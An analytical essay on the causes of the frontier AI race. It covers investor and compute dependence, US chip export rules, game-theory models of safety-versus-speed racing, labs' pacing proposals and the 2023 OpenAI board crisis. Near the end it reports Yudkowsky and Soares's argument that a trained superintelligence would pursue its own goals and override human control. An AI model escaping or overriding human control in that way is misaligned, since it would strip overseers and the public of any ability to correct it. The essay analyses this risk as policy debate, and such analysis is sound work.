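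Rikap's main case is OpenAI, which she calls a "Microsoft satellite". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, another $2 billion before ChatGPT's release and $10 billion after it, partly as credit for using Microsoft's computers. In exchange, Microsoft got privileged access to OpenAI's models, including ChatGPT's technology months before the public saw it, and OpenAI agreed not to offer the ChatGPT service through other companies' clouds. Microsoft also learned how to build machines for training large models by building them for OpenAI, then sold the same service to other customers. Rikap thinks Microsoft made a better bargain than Google, which had bought DeepMind outright, because Microsoft could sell OpenAI's products to companies reluctant to buy from Microsoft, and regulators took little notice until it offered to hire Altman in November 2023.

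Rikap states that Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI. Microsoft disputed such descriptions in December 2023, saying it owned no part of the company and was only entitled to a share of the profits. This correction fits her argument, because it means Microsoft gained its influence without being an owner in the ordinary sense.

Her account also covers two episodes that the biographies explain by personal relationships. One is the founding of Anthropic, whose founders she says left OpenAI because it had changed from a non-profit into a company that capped investors' profits. Her explanation leaves out Amodei's distrust of Altman. But one of the two men's worst quarrels was over a clause in Microsoft's contract, so the explanations overlap. OpenAI's need for Microsoft's money may have ended Amodei's trust in Altman sooner, and Amodei might have accepted the money if he had trusted Altman to defend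 the safeguards.

Rikap's other example is ChatGPT. She writes that Microsoft pushed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced language models and build an application from one it already had. If so, pressure from an investor sped up OpenAI's work on a product and slowed its research, at least for a short time (OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT). That pressure could then explain why OpenAI was making a product at all, and the false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot could explain why ChatGPT came out when it did.

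OpenAI's later deals make "satellite" look out of date, since a company firmly under Microsoft's control would hardly have been free to make them. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, though OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Four months later OpenAI took $50 billion from Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing. It has also developed its own chip with the manufacturer Broadcom.

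The broader claim holds up better, because OpenAI still relies on a few very large companies for compute, even if it can now choose among them. Anthropic is in a similar position and has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent company, Microsoft and the company that Musk founded as xAI, several of which sell competing models. OpenAI's partners now also depend on it to some extent. Stan points out that they finance much of its construction and would lose heavily if it failed, which gives OpenAI bargaining power that the small start-ups Rikap describes lack.

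It is unclear whether having more suppliers speeds up the race, and Rikap's framework allows for either result. A single dominant supplier could insist on a slower pace, as Microsoft apparently did for a while in 2022, while a company with several suppliers can turn to another if one insists on slowing down. But a supplier with stakes in several laboratories, as Amazon has in OpenAI and Anthropic, may see less reason to fund competition between them.

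### Why build larger models at all?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, questions the first step of the mechanism. It argued in a 2023 report that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology companies. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, develops this argument into a history of the industry. Around 2012 it became clear that researchers could improve existing methods substantially just with more data and compute. The large companies already had plenty of both. They quickly hired the people who knew how to use them and became a dominant presence at the main research conferences. *Artificial Power* concludes that it is "no coincidence" that the field's belief in bigger models matches the interests of the companies best able to build them.

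On this view, ChatGPT strengthened an order that had already developed under light regulation and low interest rates. In early 2023, newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI looked as if they might disrupt the market. Two years later, the institute counted Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the main players, and noted that the last two depended on larger companies for support. It also argues that talk of an arms race with China helps the industry win government support and avoid scrutiny, and that talk of AGI makes a single future seem inevitable. If so, the companies benefit from describing their competition as a race, whatever first caused it.

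These accounts are weakest where they infer that the race happened because it served large companies' interests. Larger models suited Google and Microsoft, but they also worked, as the institute acknowledges in its own history, and a poorly funded laboratory with a cheaper method would have had every reason to use it. A better test would be to find a cheaper method that large companies knew about but neglected because it would have removed their advantage. Chinese companies offer a partial example, since they have built competitive models at much lower cost, but American companies have hardly ignored them.

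Some of the institute's economic claims have held up poorly. It wrote in 2025 that no profitable uses of the technology existed or were "even on the horizon". Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier, and the company was generating cash. Customer demand now has to be a large part of the explanation for the spending, which in 2025 could plausibly be explained as speculation that public money might have to rescue. The institute also argued that big technology companies would benefit from the boom in data centres even if AI disappointed, but that looks less safe now that Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Its claim about concentration has held up better, because a laboratory that wants to compete at the frontier needs even more outside money than it did in 2025.

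The institute's report also shows that a structural account can blame people as fiercely as any biography. AI Now describes the market as something that "tech oligarchs" built and now defend, and insists that the public could choose differently. Company leaders, by contrast, often cite competition to explain why they cannot slow down, and their defenders can make the market sound like something nobody controls.

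### One man as a way into a system

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) uses the story of Altman and OpenAI to explain the wider industry, and compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires. Hao argues that they take resources that belong to others, depend on badly paid labour, dominate the production of knowledge and justify themselves by warning that a worse empire will otherwise win. That warning helps explain the race, because a company that says it must beat a dangerous competitor can argue for almost any amount of compute. Hao attributes the race to choices by a small number of people rather than to the technology itself, and above all to OpenAI's decision to bet on scale, which competitors then followed.

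In this mixed explanation, a few people first made a choice, and once it had succeeded, others were at a disadvantage if they did not copy them. The explanation relies less on Altman's character than Hagey's biography does, and it allows that a founder could matter a great deal in 2019 and much less in 2026.

Transformer's review called Hao's reporting exemplary, particularly on the Kenyan workers who suffered psychological trauma while labelling toxic material for OpenAI's filters. But it found her arguments scattered and often flimsy. Hao treats the difficulty of defining intelligence as a reason to dismiss AGI, whereas OpenAI defines AGI by what a system can do, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. She dismisses catastrophic risks as speculative and says almost nothing about the harm people can do with models that are free to download. The review also called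 her economics one-sided, because new technology has raised life expectancy and living standards over the long run, and objected to her comparisons with slavery and colonialism.

Hao says in her author's note that she did not set out to write a corporate history and that OpenAI's story is a way of seeing far beyond one company. Given that aim, Kenya and the history of research on intelligence are part of her subject. This is a fair reply to the complaint about focus, but it doesn't make a weak argument stronger.

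Transformer's objection about AGI matters more to explaining the race than its objection about living standards. Even if AI eventually makes everyone richer, Hao could still be right about who paid for it and why they hurried. But if Altman, Hassabis and their investors sincerely expect a system that can do most human work, that expectation is itself a reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. An author who regards AGI mainly as an absurdity or a sales pitch may miss this cause.

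*Muskism* (2026), by the Boston University historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff, is modelled on the study of Fordism, scholars' term for an economy of assembly lines, mass-produced goods and workers paid enough to buy them. That system spread to factories Henry Ford never ran and outlived him. A successful account of Muskism would likewise have to identify an arrangement that other companies share and that would continue without Musk.

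*Elon Musk Represents the Right's New Reactionary Modernism*, a review in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, praises the book as sharp and well written but criticizes it for focusing too much on Musk's ideology and too little on the institutions and practices that allowed him to flourish. Naming a system after Musk carries this risk, because readers remember his opinions more easily than his supply contracts and can come to see the system as an extension of his personality. The comparison with Ford would be more useful for understanding the AI industry if it began with the companies that most resemble Musk's but have the least to do with him.

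### Moonshot and the November chip rule

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it changed the company's leader but left most of its circumstances the same. The American government did roughly the reverse in November 2026, when it restricted the compute of China's AI companies and left their leaders in place.

The United States had already restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that a new rule would stop companies from getting round them this way. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November for advanced chips that go into data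 centres providing "significant" computing to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, except for qualifying customers with American headquarters.

Moonshot AI, the company in Chen's report, reacted within days by abandoning a plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the company expected that gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute.

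If the forecast is accurate, it is strong evidence that compute determines the speed of development, because the same managers, with the same ambitions, would take twice as long. But the forecast came from unnamed people only a week after the rule took effect, and it depends on Moonshot losing all access abroad, which may not happen. Smuggling or renting within China might replace part of the lost computing power. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes a reported deal for 32 servers containing chips that the United States bans from China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. A server of this kind usually holds eight chips, so the deal would have supplied about 256, far fewer than the 100,000 in xAI's Memphis machine.

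The effect of compute is also harder to isolate because, at about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic became better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.AI, another Chinese company, missed its planned November release of its next flagship model. One person told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the chip rule could now push the release into 2027. So a Chinese laboratory's pace depends on access to American models as well as American chips, and if its schedule slows next year, it would be unclear from the delay alone which mattered more.

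A shortage of compute can also lead companies to use it more efficiently. In the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If Z.AI is right, better engineering made up for a roughly threefold or fourfold difference in size, and accounts that tie progress strictly to compute would need to include such gains.

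The Moonshot case is better evidence of how chip supply affects a company's speed than of why the company competes. A shortage of chips can delay its next model, but that does not mean a supply of chips made it want to build one. Moonshot was looking for more chips despite the restrictions, so it evidently wanted to compete already.

### Timing, and theories that fit everything

Accounts centred on capital explain why companies were under constant pressure to race much better than they explain when any company began to. Google had more money and compute than OpenAI in 2022, and its researchers had published the transformer, the design that ChatGPT used, five years earlier. Yet OpenAI released the chatbot that started the rush, so resources did not decide who moved first. Low interest rates do not explain the timing either. AI Now mentions the low rates of Silicon Valley's recent past, but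 the four big spenders nearly tripled their capital spending between 2024 and 2026, when rates were well above their lows of the previous decade.

One possible answer is that Google had a profitable search business to protect and OpenAI did not. That is plausible, but the explanation came after the event. If Google had been first, the same writers could have said that the company with the most compute was bound to lead. Rikap's argument is similarly flexible. It treated OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft alone as evidence of the power of big technology companies, and it can treat OpenAI's current dependence on several of them the same way. AI Now expects these companies to gain whether the boom lasts or collapses. Each claim may be true, but a result gives little support to an account that would also have fit the opposite result. Founder-centred writers have the same problem when they use Hassabis's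 character to explain why he competed.

Capital alone is not a sufficient cause. Apple could have afforded to join the four companies in Fitzgerald's table, but it is not among them. A structural explanation would need to identify another difference in Apple's position, perhaps that it earns its money from devices and can buy models from others. The caution of Apple's managers could equally explain its absence.

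The theory would be easier to test if its supporters made predictions in advance. If fixed obligations cause haste, companies that owe the most relative to their revenue should spend less time testing a finished model than companies with plenty of cash. They should also hurry more as large payments fall due. If suppliers' influence matters, a company that gains a new investor should change its release plans in the direction the investor prefers. The evidence would come from contracts, board papers and internal testing schedules, which are as specific as an interview with a founder but harder to obtain.

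These accounts do not settle how much anyone should be excused. An Amazon executive told analysts in October that it might be more convenient to spread the company's spending over twenty-five years, but "that's not the world that we live in". This is probably true of the competition, because customers who could not get enough computing from Amazon would go elsewhere. It is less convincing as an excuse, because Amazon, with a budget of $220 billion, is the largest spender of the four, and its decisions create a good part of the pressure on the others.

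## Would competition make any leader race?

An executive who says competition leaves no choice is predicting that anyone else in the job would act the same way. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can state that prediction precisely. In the usual models, the prediction holds for some leaders but not others, depending on how much they mind losing, how dangerous they think speed is and what they expect their rivals to do.

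### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) imagines several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a care level from 0 (no care) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care level is the probability that its AI works safely, so a team that wins with a care level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

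A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". At an e of 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at an e of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper then solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Suppose there are n teams, with skill ranging from 0 to μ. A team that takes slightly less care gains a slightly better chance of winning, which matters more to it the higher its enmity, e. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when care equals μ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, the team chooses complete safety.

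With μ at 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a care level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance is 60% with five teams and zero with two. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skill then decides the result and a team gains little by taking less care.

In this model, disaster is more likely when teams know about skill levels. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ at 1, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster if each team knows only its own skill, the same if every team's skill is known to all, and 50% if teams don't know even their own. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will take less care to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal.

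Enmity is the only part of the model that depends on the competitors' personalities rather than their positions. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk emailed his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. Someone else in his place might have minded much less. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as something people can change by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. OpenAI attempted the last of these when it promised to stop competing with a rival that was close to AGI and help it instead.

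But a leader's position affects e as well. Shareholders in a company that loses the race may get nothing, and a disaster can't make their shares worth less than that. As shareholders, they have an e close to 1, even if as human beings they would much rather see a competitor succeed safely than a catastrophe. A chief executive who answers to them may act on a higher e than his own.

### Two firms, with numbers

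A smaller example with invented numbers shows more easily what changing one leader would do. Two firms each choose to be careful or fast. The risk of disaster is 10% if the winner was careful and 30% if it was fast. Firms that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a fast firm beats a careful one 90% of the time. As in the 2013 model, each firm values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

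If both firms are careful, the AI is safe 90% of the time and each firm is equally likely to have built it, so the outcome is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5(1 − e)), or 0.9 − 0.45e. If a firm goes fast against a careful rival, its probability of winning safely is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the rival's is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Going fast is then worth 0.63 + 0.09(1 − e), or 0.72 − 0.09e. The other two cases follow in the same way.

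| The firm | Its rival | Value to the firm | If e is 0.8 | If e is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.9 − 0.45e | 0.540 | 0.765 |
| Fast | Careful | 0.72 − 0.09e | 0.648 | 0.693 |
| Careful | Fast | 0.72 − 0.63e | 0.216 | 0.531 |
| Fast | Fast | 0.7 − 0.35e | 0.420 | 0.595 |

Against a careful rival, going fast is better for a firm if 0.72 − 0.09e is more than 0.9 − 0.45e, which happens when e is above 0.5. Against a fast rival, going fast is better if 0.7 − 0.35e is more than 0.72 − 0.63e, which happens when e is above about 0.07. So whatever its rival does, a firm does best to go fast if its e is above 0.5 and to be careful if its e is below about 0.07. Between those values, it does best to match its rival.

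Suppose both leaders have an e of 0.8. Both go fast and each gets 0.42, though each would have got 0.54 if both had been careful. One firm's board then replaces its leader with a more generous one, whose e is 0.3. The rival still goes fast, because that is its best choice against any opponent. The new leader also does better by going fast, getting 0.595 rather than the 0.531 from being careful, so the risk of disaster stays at 30%.

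If both firms appoint leaders with an e of 0.3, mutual caution becomes stable, since a firm that abandoned it would drop from 0.765 to 0.693. But mutual speed is also stable, so two such leaders could keep racing only because each expected the other to.

A replacement who hardly minded losing, with an e of 0.05, would be careful even against a fast rival. But the careful firm would then win only one time in ten, so the risk would fall only from 30% to 28%. Against a rival with an e of 0.3, the same replacement would end the race, because the rival would do best to match the replacement's caution. How much one leader's character matters therefore depends on the character of the rival firm's leader.

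A leader with an e of exactly 0.5 would be indifferent between a rival's safe success and a coin toss that brings either his own success or disaster. With a higher e, he would prefer the toss. If disaster means the death of everyone, few sane people would accept it. So a leader who would race against a careful rival, on these numbers, is probably either thinking of something milder than extinction or acting for shareholders who can lose only their money.

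Beliefs about danger matter as much as feelings about rivals. If going fast carried a 60% risk instead of 30%, even a leader with an e of 1 would be careful against a careful rival, and two leaders with an e of 0.8 could both stay careful. Two chief executives with the same character and the same investors could behave differently because one found the evidence of danger more convincing.

### Can the danger itself stop a race?

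Newer models give different answers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleak conclusion. In that model, a catastrophe would hurt every competitor no matter who caused it, so the harm cancels out when a competitor compares moving first with waiting, and it moves first for fear of coming second. This reasoning is weaker if a competitor's own haste adds to the danger, as it does in the two-firm example. Slowing down then reduces the danger somewhat, which can make it worthwhile if the danger is large enough.

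Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about governments. They assume that racing to build an AI far more capable than people carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they allow for catastrophe being much worse than losing to a rival. When two states are close together and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. When they fear catastrophe somewhat more, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, as in the matching case of the example. When they fear it more still, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races to catch up. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, but the paper concedes that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

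*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that care only about profit. Each can change its speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that ends all profits becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. The only equilibrium is a race when the risk is low and pacing when it is high, while both are possible at intermediate risk. So even purely selfish firms can restrain themselves. Restraint might be easier in reality, because the model's firms ignore any harm a disaster does to the rest of the world.

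The two economists also reverse the 2013 finding about knowledge. When firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the others respond. The results conflict because teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot react to one another, while firms in the newer model can punish cheating later. Real companies release models every few months and watch one another closely, so the newer assumption seems more realistic.

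*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the effect of competition. It models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule bound all three to the pace that was best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder.

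These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their compute into research. Gan therefore assumed that laboratories race at a certain speed and calculated how strong the competition must be to explain it. The model cannot show that a different leader would have raced, because its laboratories are identical.

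Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where each repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe choices earned more in every round but raised the chance of losing everything at the end, and nobody knew when the game would stop. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. The experimenters also measured players' attitudes to risk but found no support for these playing a role.

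That is some evidence that a leader's position matters more than personality, but it is weaker than it seems. A taste for gambling is different from minding a rival's success, and an unsafe player in this game risked only his own winnings. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tested language models in the same game, also found that people's strategies varied more than the models' did, so the rules alone did not determine how people played.

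### What the executives say

Altman used this logic before OpenAI existed. In the May 2015 email that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, he told Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published in 2023, gives a similar argument as one of two reasons for building the technology at all. It argues that stopping development would be risky and difficult because the technology costs less to build every year and more groups are trying.

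Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would prefer to go more slowly if others did too. On a panel at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a slower pace would be better for society but would need coordination, and in an interview there he said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. On the same panel, Amodei said that if America stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out. In the model's terms, Amodei was saying that enmity between them was low and that the problem came from a third player.

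By September Amodei had set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic to the first step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, whether or not competitors did the same. The other two steps, limits on the pace of progress within democratic countries and then an agreement with authoritarian ones, depend on rivals and governments. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

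The step that Anthropic took alone is the one that slows it down least, as the models would predict. The step could still be useful, because evaluators inside a company can detect the hidden progress that makes pacing hard to sustain.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also accepted that putting safety first would mean giving something up.

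None of this is strong evidence about anyone's character. In the two-firm example, even leaders with an e of 0.8 would vote for a rule that made both firms careful, since they would get 0.54 instead of 0.42. A ruthless competitor and a reluctant one would sign the same open letter. A leader who promises to slow down if everyone else does also gives up nothing until everyone else agrees.

The agreement the companies reached is weaker than the one they describe. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In that model, the accord could reduce risk by making companies more careful, but it does not slow them, because each still gains as much as before from getting ahead.

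### The exchange over limits

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure that a limit on speed might use. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower scores are better. He published OpenAI's own figures, though they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for doing this "at a real cost to itself". Such openness makes the race more dangerous in the 2013 model, but allows rivals to trust one another in Fudenberg and Koh's.

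Altman and Brockman set out the policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing that they have adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to the same. They also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. They want competition within agreed limits, which is roughly the policy that follows from the models.

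In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Limits that evolve can certainly disappear, and the essay leaves future negotiation to decide when they should.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's equivalent figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using this measure as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, and companies could easily game it. It would also push companies that could no longer compete on the first stage of training to compete harder through more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from trial and reward.

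Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast over time as the best ones did. If that also held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by half at most, and probably by less once companies put all their effort into getting around it.

OpenAI and Anthropic, though bitter rivals, answered each other with data within days. If Amodei's distrust of Altman decided everything, Anthropic would have had little reason to respond with data of its own. But sharing a chart is much easier than delaying a product, and neither company had yet agreed to a numerical limit.

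### "Someone else will"

Critics have long complained that anybody can use this kind of reasoning to justify almost anything. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will work faster. Williams thought that a person's own commitments should count for something, and that George need not treat himself as a mere means of keeping the other man out.

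Altman's 2015 argument is weaker than the case for George taking the job, because George would at least keep somebody else out of it. DeepMind carried on as before when Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, so they added a laboratory. In the 2013 model, with maximum enmity and μ at 1, going from one team to two raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. A founder could answer that a lone team's perfect care is only an assumption of the model, and that Google with no competitor might have been careless or abused its power. This is a serious answer, but it defends OpenAI as a check on Google rather than showing that its founding made no difference.

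The belief that competition would make any leader race can also help to make itself true. If each leader's best choice is to do what the other does, a race may continue only because both expect it to. A chief executive who keeps telling staff, investors and ministers that rivals will never stop makes that expectation more reasonable. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders could say that more and more groups were building powerful AI, but this was partly because OpenAI had shown those groups how much there was to gain.

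Leaders also try to choose whom they compete with. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to create a model about as capable as GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, that could run on an ordinary person's computer. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability [AI] or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the email after it emerged in Musk's lawsuit.

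Altman was under competitive pressure here, since he was worried about Stability. But he treated the number of competitors as something he could change, and proposed giving something away so that investors would see less point in funding anyone else. The plan could be defended on safety grounds, because fewer teams usually means less danger in the 2013 model. However, it involved releasing a model sooner than OpenAI otherwise would have, and the passage mentions rivals and their funding but no risk.

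The email is better evidence of what Altman intended than of what he achieved. OpenAI did not release a language model of that kind until August 2025, and new laboratories raised plenty of money in the meantime. But the email does count against any account in which he merely responded to outside pressure.

Defenders of the executives can fairly reply that the charge of self-fulfilling pessimism applies only to leaders who would be careful if their rivals were. If even one strong competitor would race regardless, the others are right to be pessimistic, and a company that stops alone gives up its influence over the technology and the rules. In the two-firm example, stopping alone would reduce the risk of disaster only from 30% to 28%.

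But if the disaster could kill billions of people, a leader who could make it two percentage points less likely would be making one of the largest differences anyone has ever made. He might still decide that he could do more good by staying in the race and pressing for a rule, but then it matters whether he presses for one. A leader who really feels trapped should want evaluators in his rivals' offices and his own, and should accept a binding limit even when his company is ahead. One who cites competition while resisting such measures is using it as an excuse. The pressure may be equally real in both cases, but only the second leader deserves much blame for giving in to it.

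### If nobody can win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the idea that it is better for the right people to build superintelligence first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training without understanding what they produce, so nobody can reliably give a system the goals they intend. A superintelligence made this way would pursue its own goals and have the power to override ours. On this view, no builder would control it, whether careful or reckless, American or Chinese.

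In the two-firm example, this means raising both risks of disaster to nearly 100%, so every entry in the table falls to nearly zero. A leader gains nothing by being first, and enmity stops mattering because a rival could not win safely either. Competition makes people race only if they think winning is possible, so it would not make a leader race if he believed Yudkowsky and Soares. They therefore put little hope in better chief executives and want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

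Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much difference care can make. He thinks a year or two of extra work could greatly reduce the danger, and if he is right, it matters a good deal whether the winning company took that time. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is far too hard for a year or two to help. Altman and Brockman now accept part of that case. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), their essay allows that something vastly beyond human understanding might escape human control even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. But Altman and Brockman expect the limits they call for to loosen as safety techniques improve, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop.

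## What does the 2023 OpenAI board crisis show?

In the two-firm example, a board replaces the firm's leader and the new leader simply starts work. OpenAI's board tried to do this on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had agreed to leave the board. Writers with opposite views of the AI industry cite the crisis as evidence. This is easier because Altman's dismissal and his return are separate events that may have happened for largely unrelated reasons.

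### A year of complaints

Before the 2023 crisis, researchers who later founded Anthropic asked the board to push Altman out and left when they failed, according to a New York Times report that Willison quotes. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

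Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Because the non-profit board also controlled the profit-making company, four directors could remove Altman from both the board and his job.

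Much of the evidence against Altman came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* summarises Hagey's March 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal. Murati complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. Altman responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their private meetings, until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. He had also promised both Sutskever and another scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research.

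The independent directors had complaints of their own. Altman told them that a safety panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. He did not tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, or that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund, which he described as a temporary arrangement for tax reasons. Toner also said in an interview that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

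In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had not said. Mowshowitz thinks this lie alone was sufficient reason to dismiss Altman, because he was deceiving one director about another to change who sat on the board.

Sutskever had been discussing his concerns with the independent directors, and he recalls D'Angelo asking whether he had screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and a second memo about Brockman. He sent the first to the independent directors in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

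### Five days in November

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's account, dates the vote to the day before the announcement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner vote to dismiss Altman |
| 17 November | They tell him by video call and announce it minutes later; Murati becomes interim chief executive; Brockman and Pachocki resign |
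| 18 November | Investors press for Altman's return; the board discusses that and a merger with Anthropic |
| 19 November | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's office; the board appoints Emmett Shear, former head of the video site Twitch, as chief executive |
| 20 November | Microsoft says it is hiring Altman and Brockman; OpenAI's employees threaten to follow them |
| 21 November | The board agrees to Altman's return |
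| 8 December | A committee of the new board hires the law firm WilmerHale to review the events |
| March 2024 | WilmerHale completes its review; Altman rejoins the board |

OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the board had lost confidence in him, but gave no examples. The directors did not explain their decision even to Murati, whom they had just put in charge, partly because they wanted to hide that she was their main source. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

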